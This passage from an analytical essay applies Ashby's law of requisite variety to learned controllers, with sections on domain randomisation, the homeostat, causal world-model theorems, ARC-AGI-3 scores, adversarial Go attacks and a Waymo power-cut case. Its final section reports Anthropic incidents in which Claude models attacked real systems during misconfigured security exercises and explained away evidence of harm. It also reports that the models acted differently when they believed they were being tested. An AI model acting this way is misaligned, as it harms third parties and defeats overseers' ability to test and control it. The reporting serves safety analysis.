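FLEX pumps and generators help in many emergencies because planners did not limit them to particular causes. Developers who train a controller on broad data hope it will likewise respond well in conditions nobody listed.

A learned controller whose training ends before it goes into service may still have fixed responses, as premise 2 of the residual-variety argument assumes. But it may leave fewer conditions without an adequate response, which weakens premise 1. A controller that keeps forming new responses in service contradicts premise 2. It also contradicts premise 5, that only people can supply new responses, whenever it finds a good one in time.

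### Choosing examples instead of responses

Suppose engineers want a learned controller for a steam engine's throttle. They collect n examples of engine conditions, x₁ to xₙ, and the right valve position for each, y₁ to yₙ. They also choose a *loss*, a number that grows with the size of the controller's mistake. A training procedure then adjusts the controller f to reduce its average loss:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

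Other controllers learn from a score for the results of their actions, without being shown correct answers.

Ashby described design as selection. A finished machine is one of many that the designer could have built, and selecting it takes information, which can come from more than one source. For example, one person can set a price limit for a car and another can choose a model below it. Suppose a controller faces 1,000 conditions, each with one right response out of 50. Specifying every response separately takes about 5.64 bits per condition, or 5,640 bits in total. A designer who writes the responses by hand must supply all of this information. A training procedure can get most of it from examples, so the controller can respond well to a condition that no engineer thought of.

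The examples must still contain the information needed to handle a condition, either directly or in a pattern that the condition shares with others. Someone also built the simulator that produced the examples, or chose which engines to record.

In *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) use Ashby's law to divide an AI system into a *core* that stays the same and a *periphery* that changes. They put a neural network's general calculations in the core, and its training data and adjustable parameters in the periphery. Engineers can write precise requirements for the core, but these are nearly the same for very different applications, so a safety engineer who checks them will learn little about what the network does in a particular operating condition.

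### One rule for many conditions

A controller *generalises* when it responds suitably to cases that were not in its training examples. In the coverage bound, k is the largest number of conditions that one response can bring to an acceptable outcome. Generalising acts like a larger k if we count a whole rule, such as closing the valve in proportion to the excess speed, as one response. Doubling k then doubles the maximum number of conditions that a given set of rules can cover. Training does not change how many loads a single valve position suits, because that depends on the engine.

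*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tested whether more varied data produces such rules. The researchers trained models on tasks in which tokens, the units of text a model processes, filled particular roles. Some training sets were biased so that certain tokens always filled the same role, as if some names appeared only as givers and others only as receivers. A model could then succeed by memorising which role each token filled. The researchers tested for this by reversing the assignments. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and complete bias failed, but models trained with a larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias.

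So variety in one respect, the number of tokens, protected the models against a misleading regularity in another. This is good evidence that training on broad data can lead a model to learn a more general rule. However, the researchers knew the right rule and which association to reverse, whereas the developers of a controller for an open road or a power plant often know neither.

Developers do not have to build the right rule into a model by hand. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) argues that a very general model can be enough if a good rule is among those it can express and training favours simple rules. Part of the argument rests on a standard result about a finite set of |F| candidate rules. With 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate of whichever rule training picks exceeds its error rate on n examples by at most

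√((ln |F| + ln 20)/(2n))

With a million candidates and 100,000 examples, this margin is 0.9 percentage points. With a million times as many candidates, it rises to just 1.2 points, because the number of candidates enters the formula only through its logarithm.

This guarantee assumes that the examples and the future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that this kind of analysis applies to stationary environments, whereas people often have to act in radically different ones. Suppose a controller makes mistakes in 0.1 per cent of cases like those in training, and 1 per cent of the cases it meets in service are of a new kind. Its overall error rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 per cent, if it handles all the new cases correctly, to about 1.1 per cent, if it fails on all of them. The guarantee gives no reason to expect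 one end of this range over the other.

### Simulations that vary on purpose

Developers can deliberately widen the training distribution. In *domain randomisation*, they train a controller in many versions of a simulator that differ at random in features such as colours, lighting, weights or friction.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used this method to train a neural network to locate objects for a robot. All the training images came from a simulator that gave surfaces random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, even when there were distractor objects in the scene or the target was partly hidden, and a robot used it to pick objects out of clutter.

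The method works because a feature that changes at random is useless for predicting the answer. If a block is striped in one image and spotted in the next, the network does better by relying on the block's shape. An unfamiliar wood grain on a real block is then another variation of this kind, even though no one put that grain in the simulator.

Engineers still have to choose what to vary and by how much. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), they usually start by building a simulator close to the real environment and calibrating it, so that its randomized versions cover the variability of the real world. Training on simulated friction from 0.5 to 1.0 does not cover a wet floor with a friction of 0.2. But it may cover some causes that nobody modelled, since a worn bearing, for example, can slow a robot's joint in much the same way as extra friction.

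A wider range of training conditions can also force a compromise. A grip firm enough for the heaviest object may crush the most fragile one. A controller with memory can avoid this by lifting gently, sensing how the object moves and adjusting its grip. For this reason, developers often combine domain randomisation with memory-equipped networks, which can adjust to a real robot without further training.

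### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 Ashby built the *homeostat*, a machine that changed its own settings when they failed. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The position of each magnet controlled a current to the other units, and that current pushed their magnets. The magnets either settled near the centre or swung away from it, depending on the direction and strength of the connections between units.

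Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, which set some of its connections to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches together had 390,625 combinations. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch moved to the next position, and it moved again if the magnet was still too far out two or three seconds later. The switches stopped once all the magnets stayed within range. Ashby called this *ultrastability*.

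After finishing the machine, he tested it with a complication he had not thought of while building it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. The magnets became unstable, the switches stepped through new positions, and the machine settled again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable once more, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

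Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary automatic pilot would respond to a small roll by making it worse, and would never stop. A homeostat would also worsen the roll at first, but the growing roll would trigger its switches, which would change the connections until the aircraft levelled.

Ashby had built all 390,625 combinations of settings into the homeostat, but he had not matched any of them to a glass fibre. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the machine used intrinsic variety that its current settings had left unused. Ashby's law still applied, because switching could not give the homeostat a setting outside those combinations.

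Ashby acknowledged the weaknesses of this method. Like other feedback, it was useless against a danger that did all its harm at once. It also didn't preserve earlier adaptations, so a system that had adapted to one environment and then to another had to start again if the first returned.

The machine's worst problem was time, since trying every combination at 2.5 seconds each would take more than eleven days. Ashby also calculated that a similar machine, making ten trials a second, would need about 3.2 billion centuries to find a single setting that worked in 20 different environments, if a setting had a one-in-ten chance of suiting each. Such a search becomes feasible only if the machine can adjust its parts separately. For example, six ten-position switches have a million combinations, but if the machine can test each switch alone, it needs at most 60 trials.

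### How learned controllers adapt in service

Learned controllers can start from knowledge gained in training instead of searching at random. For example, a language model's answers depend on both its parameters and its *context*, the text in front of it. If the context contains several inputs and outputs of an unfamiliar function, the model may work out the pattern and apply it to a new input without any change to its parameters. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites evidence that language models can do this even when the type of function was not in their training data.

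A throttle controller with memory could do something similar if the cord that drives its spindle breaks. Watt's governor responds the same way to a broken cord and a stopped engine, because the spindle is still in both cases. But a heavy flywheel cannot stop instantly, so a controller that had stored a normal reading from a moment earlier could infer that the cord has failed and close the valve.

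A controller with fixed parameters can form a response that nobody laid down beforehand. Someone might object that this is not adaptation, because the trained parameters already determine its response to every possible history of readings. By the same reasoning, people would not adapt either if their brains follow fixed physical laws. Ashby dealt with a similar puzzle. The homeostat followed fixed laws if an observer counted its switches as part of the system, yet the behaviour of its magnets changed.

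*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a more explicit method, in which a controller keeps a probability for each change that may have occurred and plans accordingly. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent probability that the cord is broken. The spindle then stops abruptly, which happens 90 per cent of the time with a broken cord and 0.1 per cent with an intact one. The probability of a broken cord rises to about 90 per cent. This works if the change that occurred is one of those the controller keeps a probability for. If the spindle has jammed and the cord is intact, a controller with no probability for a jam may become almost certain that the cord is broken.

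Controllers can also experiment. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* recommends that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, start with small exploratory actions in unfamiliar software and treat errors as information. For example, an agent could try an undocumented command on a test record before changing real records.

An agent that can write and run code can create responses that its developers did not supply. If it encounters an unfamiliar file format, it can write a program to read the file, check the result and correct the program. Even without writing code, an agent with ten tools can combine them into 100,000 five-step sequences. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* points out that a small set of tools can provide more variety than a large one if the agent combines them flexibly.

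Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that some adaptation is unavoidable. They reason that if the variety of a system's surroundings grows without limit, any fixed set of responses will eventually be inadequate, so the system must rely more on the part of it that changes. This holds only if the new conditions keep requiring new responses. The argument also doesn't require people to do the adapting, so it supports the search for adaptive machines as much as keeping operators.

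### What training cannot add

Ashby's law also applies to learned controllers. Training can improve how a controller chooses among its available responses, but it cannot make a 4-kilowatt heater produce 4.5 kilowatts.

If two conditions produce identical sensor readings throughout, a controller cannot tell them apart, however many examples it has seen. This does no harm if one response suits both. But if they need opposite responses, the controller must get one of them wrong unless it can take an action that reveals the difference.

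*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* applies the law to both an agent's outputs and its internal states, and whichever has less variety sets the limit. A larger model therefore cannot fully make up for a restricted set of actions or a poorly organised memory.

The response must also arrive in time. An agent that needs ten minutes to write and test a program may be useful in an office, but it cannot help an aircraft that will hit the ground in thirty seconds. Experiments also take time, and some are too dangerous to try even once.

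Finally, a controller can use only the actions its owner permits. An agent that finds the right valve but lacks permission to close it is in much the same position as an operator whose controls do not reach it. More permission gives the agent more ways to recover from a fault, but also more ways to cause harm. For example, limiting an agent to reading files prevents it from deleting the wrong one, but also from repairing a damaged one.

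### What a robust agent must have learned

To do well under many changes, a controller may need to know how its surroundings work, not only which events tend to occur together. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

The agent makes a decision based on what it observes and receives a *utility*, a number that measures how good the result is. Its surroundings are a set of variables connected by cause and effect. A *shift* changes one or more of these variables from outside, for example by fixing a variable at one value or adding a constant to it. Shifts can also occur with some probability. The agent's *regret* is the average utility of the best possible policy minus the average utility of its own.

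Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift of this kind. Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision tasks that meet their assumptions, someone who knew the agent's decisions under all these shifts could work out an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. The model is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ the largest error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, they showed that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret under these shifts.

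The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient without seeing any symptoms. Treating an ill patient is worth +1, treating a healthy one −1, and doing nothing 0, so the best policy is to treat when the chance of illness is above one half. If a fraction p of patients are normally ill and an outbreak infects a random fraction q of all patients, the chance of illness becomes

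p + q(1 − p)

If the doctor starts treating patients when q passes 37.5 per cent, p must be 20 per cent. An observer can then repeat the test on a ward where every patient takes a certain drug. If the doctor now starts treating when q passes 44.4 per cent, p is 10 per cent on that ward, so the observer can infer from the doctor's decisions that the drug halves the normal rate of illness.

The theorem is more informative than Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, but it depends on several assumptions:

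- The agent's decision does not affect the variables in its surroundings.
- The best decision depends on how those variables behave.
- The agent does well under a very large set of shifts, including changes to every variable.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that succeeds without being told needs at least the same knowledge.

The shifts do not add new variables, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still fail when something entirely new enters its surroundings.

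The theorem also does not show that broad training produces a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model from training data that lacks the information needed to identify that model. For example, an agent can learn to predict storms from records of barometer readings and storms, but it cannot learn from those records alone what would happen if someone moved the needle by hand. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two models that fit the same observations but lead to opposite decisions once someone changes a variable from outside. A developer who has seen an agent only under training conditions may not know which of the two models the agent has learned.

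Later work relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended it to agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot that moves through a factory. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent is not told which shift has occurred, so it must store its knowledge of its surroundings in memory.

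Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue goals over several steps. Suppose an agent can achieve every goal of up to n steps, with a chance of success at most a fraction δ below the best possible. An observer can then estimate from its decisions the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

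√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 50 per cent is at most about 10.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1 per cent, the limit is about 2.1 points, roughly twice the probability. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the agent has learned that the rare event can happen. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which matters for safety because many of the worst events are rare.

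Their proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its surroundings, that it never acts at random, and that the probabilities stay constant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the first two assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also removes them, and requires only low average regret instead of good performance on every goal. This weaker requirement covers more real agents, but an agent can meet it and still perform terribly in a condition that rarely comes up.

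### Does broad training replace anticipation?

Some researchers regard training data as another form of anticipation, which misses conditions just as a designer's list does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that human intelligence and its surroundings are complex systems whose statistics keep changing, so no sample can represent them adequately. On this view, a learned controller will always meet a distribution that differs from its training distribution, and good results in training guarantee nothing about its performance in operation.

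The paper is right that past data can't guarantee how a controller will perform in future conditions, but a controller can do well without that guarantee. The argument also applies to people, since a pilot's experience comes from past flights and doesn't guarantee how the pilot will handle the next one.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning method is better than the others on average over all possible problems. But only some of these problems occur in the real world, and the paper accepts that a method can do better when it suits those. Engines, roads and aircraft obey the same physical laws in unfamiliar conditions, so a learned rule may still hold there.

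In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods says he has warned of brittleness since 1987, and repeats his charge that developers wrongly expect each new advance to end it. His examples include the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the collapse of the Texas energy supply. Both are good examples of brittle systems, but neither was a failure of a controller trained on broad data, so they are weak evidence about how much such training helps.

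In his 2025 slides, Woods makes a stronger case based on Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot tell whether its model matches the world, so it may take an action that suits the model but not the actual situation. This is a serious danger with learned controllers, because a neural network normally produces an output whether or not the input resembles anything in its training data. A controller with memory or explicit probabilities can sometimes detect the mismatch, but only if its sensors pick up some sign of it. Woods thinks engineers can keep systems from being brittle, including those with new autonomous capabilities, if they design them to stretch at their limits and do not expect better algorithms to provide this ability.

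The opposite view is that training on broad enough data removes the need to anticipate every operating condition. Tobin and colleagues write that, with enough variability in the simulator, the real world may look like just another variation. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* supports this view by arguing that a general model can find a good simple rule without a designer building it in. Neither paper applies the idea to every hazardous system, but Richens and Everitt's work suggests how it could hold for some. An endless list of conditions may come from a limited number of causes, and a controller that had learned those causes would not need to have seen every combination. Its developers would still need data that reveals the causes, and the controller could still fail if a new cause appeared.

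A third view is that the residual variety of a learned controller is a matter of degree, which developers have to measure. Richens and colleagues' results fit this view, since agents need more accurate models to achieve longer goals and higher success rates, but may still miss rare events. *Large Language Models and Emergence* also supports it, reporting that some apparent abilities of language models later proved fragile, but that models trained on text could predict the behaviour of numerical systems without further training. This view seems the most defensible, because the theorems establish neither that broad training must fail outside its distribution nor that it must succeed there.

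A useful measurement must include both how often a controller meets unfamiliar conditions and how well it performs in them. Suppose one controller spends one hour in 1,000 in unfamiliar conditions and fails in half of those hours. Another spends one hour in 100 in such conditions but fails in only 2 per cent of them. The first fails in five hours out of every 10,000 and the second in two, although the second meets unfamiliar conditions ten times as often.

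Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. If developers never include a broken cord in training or testing, low average regret gives them no reason to believe that their throttle controller can tell a broken cord from a stopped engine.

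## How learned controllers fare in conditions nobody prepared for

To find out how a learned controller performs in unfamiliar conditions, people must either create those conditions or wait for them to arise by accident. Researchers have tested AI systems on games with unknown rules and against opponents with unknown strategies. In San Francisco, a power cut exposed a fleet of driverless cars to unfamiliar conditions. At the AI company Anthropic, a configuration mistake turned several security exercises into attacks on real computer systems.

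### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, describes 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. They keep 110 of the games private.

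Private games are a fairly direct test of adaptation. Developers cannot build the solutions into a model in advance, so the model has to work out the rules while it plays.

The foundation's claim that people can solve all of the games describes groups of people. It had ten members of the public try each game, and kept a game only if at least two finished every level on their first attempt. If two people in ten can solve a game, a crew of four has a 59 per cent chance of including one of them. Six or more people solved many of the games, which raises that chance to at least 97 per cent. The figure of 100 per cent also results from selection, because games that too few people could solve went back to their designers. The figure is therefore weak evidence for premise 4, that people can form adequate responses in time.

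Models get a score for each level that depends on how many actions they need:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the median number for the people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25 per cent on that level. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first of five levels, in the same number of actions as the median person, would score 6.7 per cent for the game.

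In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. The models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored lower. They either failed to finish most of the first levels or needed far more actions than people did. At that point the results supported premise 5, that only people can form the missing responses, at least for problems of this kind.

That support lasted about six months. The table gives some later scores on private games, with two different setups:

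| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but its figures for the other three recent models match their adapted scores.

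The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled to learn during a game partly because the test software discarded its reasoning and cut off the oldest part of its history. Changing two settings tripled the score. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the setup changes the model's effective variety, so a company that installs a capable model with a poor memory may find that it adapts much less than it could.

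With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that a model might need much more trial and error than people to solve the games. Astra wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned. In another setup, it could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for fighting and the guards' patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened on the grid.

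That script gave Astra a way to check whether its model matched the world, which Woods warned that literal-minded machines cannot do. The check was easy in this case because most mistakes show up on the grid at once, whereas a wrong assumption about a power plant might not show up for hours.

Developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar games, which would make these scores less surprising. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. For example, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the code numbers those puzzles use, although nobody had given it the code. To make such preparation less useful, the foundation designed the private games to differ from the 25 public ones. A model that had practised on similar games would still have to work out the rules of each new game by playing it, so its response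 would not be prepared in advance, just as a pilot's response to a new emergency is not prepared merely because the pilot has practised on others.

Supporting software that people design around particular games is much less reliable. The foundation hired researchers to build such software around three public games, then tested it on the other games. With software from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the software. The foundation could not have learned of this difference by testing only on the three games the researchers had seen.

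The recent successes are also limited to a few models. According to ARC Prize's results, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on the foundation's previous test in July 2026 but only 7.8 per cent on the new games. In September xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10 per cent on them, and in October Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored under 3 per cent. A controller that has to react quickly on a vehicle's own computer may be closer to the small models than to the ones in the table. Whether premise 5 is true of a system therefore depends on which model its owner could install.

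People can add something only if they succeed in games the model fails. This is possible with the standard setup, where the model solves only some games, but not where a model solves every game. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes a dataset for comparing people and models in detail, which combines published records of models' reasoning with recordings of people thinking aloud while they play.

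### How far the games resemble physical work

The games leave out much of what makes an emergency difficult, including time pressure. The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 had about three and a half minutes to think and act. In the games, nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, and only actions count towards the score, so a model could spend an hour on every move and still score 100 per cent.

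Mistakes in the games are also easy to reverse. People in the foundation's tests could restart a level at any time, and some games have an undo button, so a player can press a key just to see what it does. Opening a valve in a chemical plant for the same reason might start an accident. The games' rules are also deterministic, so one press is often enough to learn what a key does in a given state. The crew of Flight 232 had to learn the effect of each throttle movement while the aircraft was already climbing or descending from the previous one.

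The foundation tested every game to confirm that the available actions can solve it. In real conditions, the available actions may not be enough, as the simulator trials after Flight 232 suggested.

In other ways the games are harder than real work. Plant operators know what the plant is for, but a player has to guess the goal of the game. Operators also have manuals and drawings, and the text used to train a large model includes a lot about pumps and valves. The foundation designed the games so that such knowledge would be useless. A model that can work out the rules of an abstract game from nothing may find it easier to work out why a tank is draining.

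ARC Prize accepts that the games are narrow in scope and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls the model impressive but says that nobody yet knows how robust its ability is. He expects it to have many problems in open-ended tasks and to perform best where a computer can check the answer. This is a reasonable guess, but he had not been given early access to the model and offers no test results to support it.

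Perhaps the most important difference for safety is that the player of a new game knows it is new, while a controller in service usually has to infer from its readings that conditions have changed. In some of the clearest failures of learned systems, those readings were available but the system carried on as usual.

### Go programs that overlooked a trap

KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. Go is about as favourable a setting for a learned controller as one could design, because its rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of practice games.

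Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders, though it did not play Go well itself. In the main attack, called the *cyclic* attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of its opponent's stones. The opponent then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it can no longer save its stones.

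KataGo had the responses it needed to save the ring, but it failed to choose them early enough. Its training had not prepared it for this kind of position, probably because a program that practises against itself mostly encounters positions that its own style of play produces. Its training can include an enormous number of games and still leave out whole types of position.

This supports premise 1 for learned controllers, but it is weaker evidence about how often such conditions arise, because the attacking program searched for KataGo's weaknesses and ordinary opponents do not. Suppose engineers recorded a million ordinary games in which nobody tried a cyclic attack. The Good–Turing estimate for new kinds of losing position might be close to zero, and it would be accurate for the next ordinary game. It would be useless for a game against someone who knew the attack, because that game would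 not come from the same source. Hijackers, hackers and enemy forces also look for a controller's weak points, unlike storms and worn bearings.

The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Although these experts would normally lose to such programs, they could understand a danger that the programs failed to detect. A weaker regulator is worth keeping alongside a stronger one when it can catch dangers that the stronger one misses. However, the experts had the attacking program's games to learn from, so their success does not show that a person watching KataGo for the first time would have noticed the danger in time to correct it.

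Developers can add defences once they know about an attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- They trained the program on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack.
- They trained attackers and defenders in turn, so that each new defender had practised against the latest attacker.
- They replaced the program's neural network with one of a different type.

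Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the cyclic attack. The defended programs had apparently learned to deal with particular rings but not the general rule that an opponent can surround any ring. In terms of the coverage bound, each lesson had a small k. Tseng and colleagues concluded that developers need more diverse training and defences that generalise more efficiently.

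These tests are from 2024 and used programs built only for Go. The models that solve the foundation's games write down rules and check them, so they might not share the weakness. A player who reasoned explicitly about which groups of stones could still escape would be less likely to overlook a ring. But the results show that even in a small, fully known world, a system can perform far above human level on average and still fail in ways that its average performance does not reveal.

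### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. The failure affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos on social media showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

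Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars handled a large power cut. Its engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights. The cars treat a junction with dark lights as one where every driver must stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that they are making the safest choice. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer, adding to the congestion.

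The car's designers had listed the condition, and the support staff could have handled almost any single request, but they had not adequately prepared for the condition to affect a large part of the fleet at once. An engineer who tested one car at one dark junction would not have found this problem, because it arises only when many cars send requests to the staff at the same time.

A *shared disturbance*, one that affects many machines together, can exhaust a backup that seems generous. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each of which needs a person's help 1 per cent of the time, in requests that last two minutes. These figures are invented, not Waymo's. If the cars need help independently, an average of ten need it at any moment. A staff of 20 is then twice the average need, and more than 20 cars will need help at once less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

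If a power cut makes 300 of the cars request help at once, the last car waits nearly half an hour, because the 20 staff can clear only ten requests a minute. To keep the longest wait to two minutes, the company would need 150 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The staff are as skilled as before and each request is as easy, so Premise 4 can hold for each car separately without holding for the fleet.

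Real queues can get worse than this, because a waiting car is itself an obstacle. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School pointed out that some stopped taxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may need to move particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. In terms of the multiscale version of Ashby's law, the staff had plenty of variety at the scale of one car but too little at the scale of a city.

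People adapted during the power cut, mostly by reducing the demand for help. Police officers directed traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. These decisions matched the scale of the problem, but they took time. The company had that time because a parked taxi is safe, unlike an aircraft that has lost power.

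Waymo then began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. One message can replace thousands of answers that staff had been giving one at a time, so the new response has a much larger k. It also moves a decision from people to the machine. The change is a good remedy for power cuts, but the next shared disturbance may have another cause. If a mobile network failed, for example, the cars might be unable to receive the message or reach the staff.

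The 7,000 crossings are evidence that the cars' own response was usually adequate, but to calculate a success rate we would also need the number of junctions where a car got stuck and how long it stayed there. Waymo attributes the congestion mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. The company has an interest in how the public sees the event, but it may well be right, since thousands of human drivers were also trying to cross the same junctions.

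By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and the company says its record shows an improvement in road safety. The record contains enough ordinary collisions for a useful comparison with human drivers, but it is still short for comparing deaths, because American traffic as a whole kills only a little over one person per 100 million miles. Miles also don't measure how many disturbances have affected a large part of the fleet at once. If 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles during one power cut, the record grows by 100,000 miles but includes only one more power cut. A company could drive another 100 million miles and still experience only a few such events.

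### Models that misread a test as a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. The model was told that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

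Neither the people nor the models had prepared for an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within its intended limits. Anthropic had never tested such an exercise, and the people who set up the exercises believed that the models could not reach anyone outside.

In July the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation, as they often wrote in their reasoning. In September it revised this explanation, saying that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs and that the models had disregarded or misinterpreted considerable evidence that the systems were real.

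The most serious case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers took the computer outputs it had seen during the exercise and showed them, one at a time and without the earlier context, to other copies of it. These copies were much more likely to recognise the outputs as signs of a real system. The model therefore had the information it needed and could interpret it, so better sensors would not have helped. But in the middle of the task, it kept reaching the conclusion that let it continue.

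People misread their surroundings in similar ways. During the accident at Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel made it look as if a relief valve had closed when it was still open. For more than two hours, the operators interpreted other readings to fit their mistaken picture of the plant. The leak stopped after a supervisor suggested closing a second valve. He had just arrived and, like the fresh copies of the model, had not spent hours explaining the evidence away.

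Misreading the situation explains only part of this behaviour. When the researchers reran the exercise from various points with clearer evidence that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning that the model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could hurt someone. A second model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. A third investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Stopping may have been luck, since the model continued in most of the reruns.

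These incidents count against premise 2, because the models worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a time and found many new ways round obstacles. They also show why the premises refer to *adequate* responses. A model that misreads its situation can adapt very effectively to the wrong problem and do harm in the process. Such a mistake can do more harm when the model is better at finding new responses, so a designer cannot rely on resourcefulness alone for safety.

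These incidents give little reason to rely on human backup either. An operator could easily have supplied the missing response by unplugging a cable, and people had many hours to stop each run, but nobody was watching closely enough to see the need. One incident took place in January, and Anthropic's staff found it only in August, when they searched old records.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious as these four. The search is weak evidence about the risk in similar conditions, because hardly any of those records involved a model that had instructions to attack something and an internet connection it was not supposed to have. The company therefore built a simulated copy of the situation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of trials. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did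 so in roughly 30 per cent.

The improvement is large, but Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world. In the copy, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. Developers face this difficulty whenever they test how a capable model responds to unfamiliar conditions, because signs of a test may change what the model does.

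### Recognising a new condition and responding to it

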